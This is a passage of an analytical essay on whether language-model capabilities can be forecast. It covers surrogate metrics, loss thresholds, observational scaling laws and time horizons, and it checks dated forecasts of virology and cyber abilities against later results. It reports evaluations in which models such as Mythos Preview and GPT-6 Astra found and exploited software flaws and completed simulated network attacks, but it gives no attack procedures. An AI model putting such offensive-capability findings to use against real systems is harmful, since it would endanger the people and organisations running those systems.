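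Still, these are good forecasts. The emoji task is a standard example of an emergent ability, and the small models would have scored zero on an ordinary test of it. But the target model still failed at least 94% of the time on every task, so the forecasts cover the flat part of the curve and leave the steep rise untested. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried the method on models with 10 billion parameters or more. They also made no forecasts for the eight tasks on which they looked for accelerated emergence. Five showed it, and on the other three at least one of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

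OpenAI's registered forecast of how often GPT-4 would write working code spanned a much larger gap between the smaller models and the predicted one, a thousandfold or more. Hu and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not disclose its method and that the company itself said some abilities still could not be predicted.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice tests. On a question with four options, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, which hides any small improvement in a weak model. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) traced, step by step, where predictability is lost between a model's raw probabilities and its published score on these tests.

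They used families of small public models with many versions saved at different points in training. The Pythia family, for example, has eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and they tested eight of these versions for each size.

The calculation begins with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. Taking the exponential turns the logarithm back into a probability, p(correct), and leaves the models in the same order. The next step discards everything except the options on offer and rescales:

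relative probability = p(correct) / (sum of p over all the options).

Predictability fell most when the researchers calculated the correct option's probability relative to the wrong options, because the score then also depended on how probable the wrong options were. The share of questions whose scores closely follow computation dropped from about 90% to 40% at this step. Converting the relative probabilities into a Brier score changed little, but converting them into accuracy, which is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, reduced predictability further. The order of the steps, from most to least predictable, held in 82% to 90% of the comparisons, depending on how the researchers measured correlation.

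Invented numbers for one four-option question show how this can happen.

| Model | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Each other wrong option | Relative probability | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0.40 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 10% | 12% | 1% | 0.42 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Large | 40% | 30% | 1% | 0.56 | 1 | 0.37 |

The probability of the correct answer rises steadily from 2% to 40%, and a forecaster could probably extend that curve. But the medium model gets the question wrong where the small one gets it right, and its Brier score is also worse. In the real data, models that gave the same probability to the correct answer differed by many orders of magnitude in the probabilities they gave to the wrong ones.

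Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such accidents do not cancel out over a long test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of the two was close to beating the correct answer. A forecaster therefore learns little about any single question from the average probability of wrong answers, and would need a separate curve for every option of every question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as computation increases, which gives some hope that such curves exist, but the researchers leave open whether anyone can extend them to larger models.

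This is probably the best support for the claim that nobody knows the right surrogate metric in advance, and it comes from the critics. It shows that a forecaster can pick a smooth, predictable surrogate, forecast it correctly and still mispredict accuracy. It applies much less to tasks where a model writes its own answer and tries repeatedly, since success then depends only on how often an attempt passes.

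*U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) gives a real example of a wrong option that gains probability. A question in MMLU, a broad exam with about 14,000 questions, asks from where heat *doesn't* flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models trained with less than about 3·10^22 operations gave an average probability of 0.18 to the correct option and 0.29 to the option that would be correct without the word "doesn't".

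Wu and Lo tested 56 models and sorted the questions in six multiple-choice tasks by difficulty. As models got larger, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, fell, and rose again. The two patterns roughly cancelled out in the smaller models, so overall accuracy stayed flat. It climbed once performance on both groups was improving. A forecaster who looks at easy and hard questions separately can therefore see signs of a coming rise that the overall curve hides.

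Wu and Lo turned this into a forecasting method. Using only models from before the climb, they fitted one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, averaged the two, and converted the result into accuracy. On three tasks, this came closer to the actual rise than a simple S-shaped curve did. However, they located the start of the climb by eye, on a plot that included the larger models, and chose the shapes of their curves to suit patterns they had already seen. Someone forecasting one generation of models earlier would have had fewer points on each curve and no way of knowing that a climb came next. Wu and Lo's complaint that other people's forecasts usually include some models already past the jump is also fair.

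### Loss as a guide to abilities

Developers can forecast loss well, so a reliable link between loss and abilities would make abilities much easier to forecast. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues tested models of different sizes trained on the same text and found that those with the same loss had nearly the same scores on 12 datasets. On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (two broad exams and two sets of school mathematics problems), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

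Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and on up to 500 billion tokens of text. These models stayed close to chance on the same four datasets. A developer who had trained only those 28 would have known how to lower the loss, but not that performance would rise above chance at a loss of 2.2. Du and colleagues found this threshold from models that had already crossed it, so they fitted it to known results rather than forecasting it. The threshold can help later developers who use the same data.

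*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more varied set of models. If the mix of training data stays fixed, models with the same loss have similar abilities even when their architectures differ. Each task has its own curve relating ability to loss, which is "not always predictable or even monotonic", and the scaling law determines how much compute it takes to reach a given point on that curve. So a developer can work out the compute needed for a lower loss than anyone has yet reached, but not what a model with that loss will be able to do.

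Developers also change their data from one generation to the next, which makes the link between loss and abilities less dependable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in their abilities. The updated survey by Berti and colleagues states that loss and abilities can become completely unrelated when a test differs from the training text.

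How often does the link hold? Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They checked whether scores followed the usual formula,

y = a·exp(c·x) + b,

where y is the score, x measures how poorly the model predicts a held-out text, and a, b and c are constants. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 got worse with scale, reversed direction, jumped, or showed too much noise or no trend at all.

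The choice of held-out text also mattered. On one set of questions about conversations, models trained on the RedPajama text collection appeared to improve sooner than models trained on another collection, C4, when the researchers measured loss on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on program code. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research teams had used. Performance on a test of common-sense knowledge reversed direction in one team's results but followed a clean curve in the other's, perhaps partly because the teams offered different numbers of answer options.

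The 39% is the share of tasks on which the formula fitted existing models. It does not measure how far off any forecast was, and a task that fits badly may still follow some other curve. One apparent failure, on a set of yes-or-no questions, arose only because the models in one study were too similar in loss to reveal the trend. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better techniques may help. Even so, anyone who assumed in 2025 that a new task would scale predictably would have been wrong about most tasks in this collection. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also describes scores on tasks as noisier than loss, but cites a 2025 study in which accuracy often followed simple power laws when researchers controlled the training conditions.

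### Predicting one test from others

A different approach starts from what a model can already do. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected standard test results for 77 public models from 21 families. They summarized each model's results with three numbers, which together captured about 97% of the variation. One of these, roughly a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80%. An S-shaped curve relates the three numbers to a model's score on another task.

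They checked the method by fitting it to the 47 models trained with at most 8.4·10^22 operations, the amount used for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, and predicting the scores of 30 models trained with more. The largest Llama 2 took about ten times as much computation as the 7-billion-parameter version. They tested four tasks that the 2022 survey had listed as emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, and could often predict where models would rise above chance from models that were barely above it. On two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the computation cut-off to a quarter of that amount because too many models below the original cut-off were already nearly perfect, which made the test harder. Predictions from training computation alone, which David Owen had tried earlier in 2024 with public models, had much larger errors.

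Ruan and colleagues also tested their formulas on models released after the formulas were published, which most forecasters have not done. They published the formulas in May 2024 and in September checked them against 20 models released since, including one from Meta with 405 billion parameters. The formulas predicted the new models' performance on the emergent tasks well.

The formula's weakness is that it needs a new model's scores on the standard tests to predict its score in Persian, so someone must already have trained the model. The method can save an evaluator from running an expensive test, but a developer cannot use it alone to predict what a planned model will do. The researchers show that general ability rises steadily with computation within a model family, so a forecaster could predict general ability first and then the task score, but the errors of both steps would add up.

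They tried the same approach on AI agents, which are programs that use a model to act over many steps. They accurately predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks from weaker models' results. Agent tasks are closer to what dangerous-capability evaluations measure, but this was a backtest, so GPT-4's results were already known, and each collection had only one or two strong models to predict.

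*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network. Researchers at New York University trained the network on the records of public models to extend a series of accuracy scores, using the losses on individual tokens as additional input. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for an S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families and tasks not in its training data. A small average can still include a few large errors, which matter most for safety. The method also needs earlier scores to extend, so it is more useful during a training run than before one.

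Snell and colleagues fine-tune weaker models to bring out an ability early, and their method needs no results from the larger model. They suggest that policymakers, among others, might use such forecasts to prepare for deception, biological risks and malicious software agents. To forecast those abilities, however, a developer would have to collect examples of the dangerous task and train models to do it.

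Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) reports on researchers who borrow statistical ideas from measurement science and education. School test designers have long estimated question difficulty separately from student ability. That method would suit AI forecasting because Wu and Lo found that performance on easy and hard questions can move in opposite directions.

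### When training runs differ by chance

All these methods assume that models of the same size will get the same score. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that small models differing only in their random starting points split into successful and failed training runs. In one experiment, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on numbers of 40 digits. A researcher who trained one model at each size might see a jump or a gradual rise, depending on luck.

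The runs still split when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous equivalent of exact match. To look for the effect in real language models, they took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last layers to random values, and retrained them on news text mixed with exam questions, 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the text was exam questions, some copies of the smaller model scored near 0% and others at least 25%, while nearly all copies of the larger model scored at or above chance.

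The two groups in this experiment differed mostly in whether the models had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format at all. That is a modest ability, and resetting two layers is a low-compute substitute for training a large model from the beginning. The experiment is therefore only suggestive about models of the size that companies release.

If the effect occurs in large models, better metrics cannot remove it. Suppose half of all runs would score 90% on a task and the other half 5%. A forecast of 47.5% would match the average but be off by 42.5 points for every model. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, successful runs eventually made up most of the total as models grew, so the uncertainty is greatest over a limited range of sizes.

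### Reinforcement learning and time to think

Forecasts of this kind start from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But recent reasoning models owe much of their performance to further training by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of attempts that earn a reward, and to using more computation while they answer. A formula that relates scores only to the number of parameters and the amount of training text doesn't include either factor.

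Part of the effect of extra computation is easy to calculate. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds on 6% of attempts, about the rate of the larger model in the first row of Hu and colleagues' results, has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99.8% chance in a hundred. Real tests mix easy questions with nearly impossible ones, so the average chance would rise more slowly with more attempts. Even so, when Hu and colleagues gave four small public models up to 10,000 attempts at questions about dates and films, the models answered most of them correctly at least once.

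Whether a model "can" do a task therefore depends on how many attempts the user can make and whether the user can recognise a success. A programmer can run code to see if it works, but someone with ten thousand plans for a laboratory experiment cannot try them all. A forecaster who has measured p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, can allow for repeated attempts. Longer reasoning within an attempt is harder to allow for because it changes p.

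Reinforcement learning also changes p, so a curve fitted to smaller models trained without it may badly underestimate the next model. The 2024 interim report estimated that many techniques applied after pre-training give gains worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, which is about twice the gap that Hu and colleagues' forecasts covered.

Forecasts can include techniques that researchers already know. Ruan and colleagues used weak models to predict how much stronger ones would gain on school mathematics from two such techniques, prompting for step-by-step reasoning and taking the most common of five answers. Both predictions were fairly accurate, and the step-by-step prompt helped more as models became more capable. This weakens Wei's point that experiments on small models misjudge such prompts, at least when a forecast draws on many models. But it doesn't show that forecasts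 can account for techniques not yet known. The researchers' advance test of emergent tasks covered only pre-trained base models released by 1 September 2024, so it did not include o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, which came out later that year.

Forecasters could also give every model the same further training before comparing them. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a 2024 study found that this makes scores look more predictable, although differences between older and newer models complicate the comparison. Forecasting has barely been tried on the hardest tests. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, from May 2026, names graduate-level science and olympiad programming as reasoning tasks that earlier methods had not been tested on.

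### Half the computation and a tenth of it

| Forecast | Gap in training computation | Error | Fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's success at writing code | A thousandfold or more | Not comparable, because OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems | Yes |
| Retrying until an answer passes | 2.6-fold | 0.05% to 21% of the true rate | Claimed for writing code |
| Emergent tasks from other test scores | Tenfold within the Llama 2 family | Much smaller than when using computation alone | The formula, but not the new model's scores |
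| Easy and hard questions separately | From below a jump to above it | Smaller than with an S-shaped curve | No |
| Neural network that extends earlier scores | Varies | 1.99% on average | No |

Wei claimed that some behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the computation. Hu and colleagues forecast performance on three tasks across a slightly wider gap, with relative errors mostly below 10%. One of those tasks is a well-known case of emergence. If Wei had named it, the result would count against his claim, at least for the flat part of the curve. He did not name the behaviours he meant, so he can reply that he was thinking of others, such as tasks on which performance falls and then recovers. Wu and Lo's work suggests that separating easy questions from hard ones may give warning of some recoveries, but only a forecast made before a recovery could show that it does.

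The evidence in Wei's favour is also indirect. Schaeffer and colleagues explain why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict, and Lourie and colleagues count how often a formula fits, but neither paper reports a forecast that failed across a factor of two. That figure has little support, though a good deal of evidence supports the weaker claim that performance on some tasks is hard to forecast.

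Barak doubted that even a precise forecast of a model's loss would show which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the computation cannot. Du and colleagues found an example on four datasets, where their smaller models gave no sign of what happened once loss fell below a threshold. OpenAI, however, predicted GPT-4's success at writing code across a gap in computation far larger than tenfold, but only for problems that smaller models sometimes solved. Ruan and colleagues also predicted across a tenfold gap for one family of models, partly from the larger models' own scores on other tests.

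None of these studies ran the test needed to address Barak's doubt. In that test, a forecaster would take a large set of tasks that every existing model fails, use models trained with a tenth of the computation planned for the next model to predict which tasks it will solve, and publish the list before training it. Hu and colleagues came closest by fitting separate curves to individual questions, but their forecast covered a 2.6-fold gap, and they judged it by the larger model's average success rate. A list of named tasks would be a much riskier prediction than an average and more useful to an evaluator, who needs to know which tests to prepare.

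## Whether dangerous capabilities arrived when forecasters expected

The scaling studies mostly use smaller models to forecast how well larger ones will perform ordinary skills, such as writing code or answering exam questions. Governments and developers would rather know when a model will be able to help make a virus or break into a computer network. Several groups have made dated forecasts, and enough of the dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

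A forecaster can get a date badly wrong even when capabilities improve smoothly. Suppose models can handle tasks that take a person 10 minutes, and this length doubles every four months, but a forecaster assumes it doubles every eight. She expects 80-minute tasks in two years, and they arrive in one. In a sudden jump, by contrast, a new model does much better than the trend in earlier models would suggest. Only a jump resembles what researchers claimed in 2022, but a wrong date can leave people just as unprepared.

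### A virology test that a model passed years early

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most participants expected that an AI model would first match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, after 2030. Working with the organisation SecureBio, the institute then found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched that team by April 2025. Models had probably also met a second condition from the survey, which was giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

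The forecast was wrong by five years or more, but that error is poor evidence of a jump in capabilities. The institute compared one model's score with the forecast date, and a single score can't show whether earlier models' scores had been rising steadily. The experts also seem to have been as wrong about the present as about the future, since a model reached the result within months of the survey. Testing the models available at the time would have corrected much of the error. This supports the 2022 argument's claim that people often don't know what existing models can do.

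Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices little instruction and eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or with language models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports what 77 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), biosecurity experts and virologists expected.

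| Group of novices | Median forecast | Virologists' median | Superforecasters' median | Completed all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 30% | 8% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 40% | 16% | 5.2% |

The rates in the last column correspond to about five successes in the internet group and four in the group with model access. If the true rate in the internet group had been 12%, five or fewer successes would still occur about one time in eleven, so that forecast may have been sound. A true rate of 27% in the model group would almost never produce as few as four. The forecasters therefore overestimated how much models from the summer of 2025 helped novices, around the time that other forecasters had underestimated a model's score on virology questions.

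This is good evidence for the restated claim that benchmarks do not predict harm, although here the benchmark overstated the danger. The trial's main result counted only people who finished all three tasks, so a model that helped many people finish only two would have appeared useless.

The median expert in the 2025 study put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best team of virologists. Parry and colleagues' forecasters also gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028, although o3 had already met that condition. The median fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the trial's results. The two studies surveyed different people and did not ask exactly the same question, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that forecasters gave the test less weight once a model had passed it.

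### Agent benchmarks at the end of 2025

For AI agents, a trend and a crowd forecast some of the same scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published a forecast in February 2025 for January 2026. They started from a model's release date, *t*, because companies rarely disclose training computation any more. A straight line gives the rating, *z*, that the best model released at that date should have on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare pairs of answers, and an S-shaped curve turns the rating into a test score, *y*:

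z = c·t + d

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e·z + f))).

The constants c, d, e and f come from past models. In backtests on six other benchmarks, the typical error was about 9.5 percentage points, but some of those forecasts were for only two months ahead.

Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for agents with simple software and for agents with the best published software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with their simple setup and 62% with the best public one. The record scores at the end of 2025 can test only the forecasts for agents with the best software, so the table uses those wherever Pimpale and colleagues made them. The crowd is 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest, and the outcomes come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

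| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Crowd's median | Trend forecast | Best score by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: research engineering (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | none | 72.6% |
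| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | none | 40.7% |

The survey respondents did well on research engineering and mathematics. The trend missed research engineering by 0.40, about a quarter of the range that seemed possible. Pimpale and colleagues had warned of this kind of error, because they fitted their curves almost entirely to models from before the new training methods for step-by-step reasoning. Their data for this test also came from agents that METR had not put much effort into optimising. Many of the survey respondents knew about the new reasoning models and allowed for them.

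Both methods gave forecasts that were too low on Cybench, by 20 and 16 points. Cybench is the only one of these tests that measures a plainly dangerous ability. Epoch AI reviewed the reasons forecasters had given and found two likely causes. Some had reasoned from the difficulty of the test instead of extending the trend, and many had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. The second group was partly forecasting what companies would publish, which trends in capabilities can't predict.

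The timing error was moderate. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for well-equipped agents were 66% in January 2026 and 90% around December. An S-curve through those points reaches the actual score, 82%, in about July, so that score came roughly six months early. Their 95% interval for reaching 90% ran from April 2026 to April 2029. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to selected partners, reported that the model had solved every challenge in a 35-task subset of Cybench's 40. Some model had therefore passed 90% at or before the very start of the interval.

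Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% for the same change in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, and the outcomes depended on OpenAI's judgement as well as its models. Epoch AI thinks the main mistake on the third question was to underestimate how much models could help non-experts with biology.

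The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* surveyed another panel of experts between 20 November and 20 December 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost at once.

A reader noted under the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which no model had solved before. A model that solved 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about once in twenty tries, so when many models take the test, one may score that high by chance. The experts were probably too cautious, as the institute had also found on three older benchmarks, but five solved problems are too little evidence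 to say the result came "five years early".

### Measuring ability in hours

Percentages on a fixed test are awkward for long-range forecasts, because they stop at 100. METR introduced a measure with no upper limit, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a given chance of success. Length here means the time a human expert needs. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR has each model attempt every task about eight times, and times people on the same tasks. METR then fits a curve of roughly this form:

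P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance is one half. Setting it to 80% instead gives t = h·4^(−1/b). A model with a 50% horizon of an hour and b = 1 has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and with b = 0.5 it has one of less than four minutes.

The time horizon suits the argument about metrics. METR scores most tasks as passed or failed, but the horizon combines these scores into a continuous number, and people chose it before the 2026 models existed. If it grows by a constant factor each month, forecasters can extend it as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, as developers do with loss.

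Time horizons are still a rough measure. METR (2026) puts the error at a factor of about two in each direction, which is about four months of progress either way if horizons double every four months. METR also found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models interpret images poorly. A forecast for one ability therefore can't be used for another.

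### Cyber capability from November 2025 to May 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same method to hacking. In its main set of tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that AISI estimated it had an 80% chance of completing a task that takes an expert 16 minutes.

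In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, and the British government repeated the figure in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI's internal estimate was 4.7 months. The horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second.

Part of that change may come from the choice of starting point, because AISI fitted the February figure to models since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Lyptus Research, using its own tasks and ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 9.8 months when it counted from 2019 and 5.7 months when it counted from 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any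 single model is left out.

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded both doubling rate trends". With the token limit in place, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of more than eight hours on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt.

Lyptus had found that Anthropic's previous leading model, Opus 4.6, could complete tasks about three hours long half the time. At Lyptus's faster rate, growing from three hours to eight should have taken about eight months, but Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, about two months after Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because the two organisations used different tasks.

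This is the closest thing in the record to a failed forecast of a dangerous ability from a continuous metric fixed beforehand. Defenders of the restated claim that nobody knows the right surrogate in advance could fairly cite it. But AISI had not made a forecast. It calls its curve an imperfect model and "not a future prediction", and it leaves open whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Also, no defender of the claim had predicted that forecasts would fail in cyber.

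### Cyber alone or everything at once

Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that average performance is predictable but particular abilities are not. A break from the trend in cyber capability fits that argument best if general ability stayed on its own trend at the same time.

Some evidence suggests that dangerous capabilities arrived when forecasters expected. AISI recalculated METR's trend for software tasks and got a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it, so adding the model barely changed the slope. Epoch AI's public capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, also stayed close to its trend in 2026.

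Anthropic's own version of that index showed progress speeding up. It uses a method from school test design to put benchmarks and models on one scale, and it includes many benchmarks that only Anthropic can see. Anthropic compared how fast its models improved before and after a chosen date. Progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after that date, depending on which of three earlier models was used to set it.

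The error bars on Mythos Preview's score are wide because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the model precisely. The trend also covers only Anthropic's models, and one company's progress can speed up while the best score across all companies rises at the usual rate. But if Anthropic's index is right, the model's leap in cyber capabilities may have been part of a broader leap, and a forecaster who knew its general score in advance might have predicted much of the cyber leap.

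How sharp the change looks depends on the cyber test. On CyberGym, where a model tries to reproduce 1,507 known weaknesses in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Mythos Preview failed about half as often, which is a big improvement but hardly a new kind of ability.

AISI's simulated company networks gave a more dramatic result. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before. Completing a whole attack is an all-or-nothing score, so the formula from the metric critique applies, with a chance of p^32 for 32 steps:

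| Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |

The steps of a real attack are not independent or equally hard, but a first completed attack may well reflect a modest gain in reliability. The headline events of spring 2026 are therefore weaker evidence of a jump than the break in the time horizon, which is a continuous measure and so can't be explained this way. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reports AISI's first tests of the model, describes the change in measured terms, as a "step up" in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

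AISI had since received a later version of the same model, which completed both networks. Within weeks, an evaluator who had tested only the earlier version would have been underestimating the model. This supports the restated claim that abilities grow after testing. However, the developer made this improvement, whereas Anderljung and colleagues were mainly worried about what users might discover.

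### What the developers expected

Neither company has published a forecast of these abilities made before testing. Anthropic writes that early signs during training pointed to "very strong general capabilities" in Mythos Preview. It was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before wide internal use began on 24 February 2026. It says it found the "striking leap" in cyber abilities during testing. That leap included finding and exploiting zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers.

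Anthropic had earlier asked the previous model, Opus 4.6, to turn weaknesses in the Firefox browser into working attacks. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which was a warning that the ability already existed in a weak form. A researcher who counts rare successes, as Hu and colleagues did, would treat this as a measurable starting rate. But a single rate doesn't establish a trend, so it could not have shown when the next model would succeed often.

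OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra is similar. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, said that after several days of tests the company had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets by itself. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had decided that Astra met this definition. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a protected browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running it.

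OpenAI had foreseen this kind of ability by December 2023, when it first published its framework. It also had warning that its models were getting closer, since in February 2026 it treated a model as High in cybersecurity, the level just below Critical, for the first time. But it apparently had not forecast when the ability would arrive. Its post of 7 August bases the conclusion on the new tests and expert assessments and mentions no earlier forecast, though OpenAI may have made forecasts that it didn't publish.

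The critics' prediction that people would see dangerous abilities coming was therefore fairly accurate about direction but badly off on timing. Anyone who read the published trend knew that models were getting better at hacking, and Shevlane and colleagues had put cyberattack on their list in 2023. But people who planned around an eight-month doubling time had much less time than they thought. Ng's "plenty of time" is hard to score because he never said how many months would be enough. OpenAI's models took about seven months to go from High to Critical, which might be enough time to restrict access to a model but is short for organisations that have to repair old software.

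### When a model passes every test

The size of the break in cyber remains unknown because the best models now complete nearly all the test tasks. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts it will succeed 80% of the time, so estimating it requires tasks the model often fails. If the model fails almost none, the curve crosses 80% beyond the longest task, where there are no data. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours.

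Six long tasks are also too few to fill the gap. A model that could do 80% of all eight-hour hacking tasks would have a 26% chance of being able to do any six chosen at random. Perfect results on six therefore cannot establish even an 80% success rate, and running the same six again doesn't help. AISI can still calculate a horizon only because it limits tokens, since models succeed too often without the limit. But the limit is a fortieth of the 100 million tokens that AISI allows in its simulated networks, and even there performance would probably improve with more.

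METR has the same problem with software. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview was the first model to score in that range, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR thinks that its tasks could still identify a much more capable model, but that results in that range are too unstable for precise comparisons or for extending a trend.

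As a result, some forecasts can't be marked right or wrong. On 7 April, before METR had published its result, Donahue (2026) predicted in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* that Mythos Preview would have a time horizon of about 16 hours. He had fitted a curve to the general capability scores and measured horizons of 14 earlier reasoning models. The horizon could have turned out much higher or lower than he predicted. METR's result put it somewhere above 16 hours, so the forecast may have been nearly exact, or, if the true figure is 40 hours, too low by more than a factor of two.

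Pass rates stop being informative even sooner. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about its best models. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known weaknesses into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training. It therefore built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this version than OpenAI's previous model, and it also used two previously unknown flaws that it had found itself.

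METR is developing longer test tasks, and AISI is developing test networks with active defences. These will make it possible to tell strong models apart again, but the new scores won't be directly comparable with the old ones. Forecasters can connect the two sets of scores only if evaluators run some older models on the new tasks, and those models may fail nearly all of them.

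## Whether testing rules changed with the evidence

If developers test their models because nobody can foresee what the next one will do, they should be able to test less often when forecasts prove accurate, and should test more often after bad surprises. AI companies wrote testing intervals into their policies in 2023 and 2024 and have revised those policies several times since, usually giving reasons, so the revisions allow a rough check of whether the rules changed in this way.

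### How unpredictability became an interval

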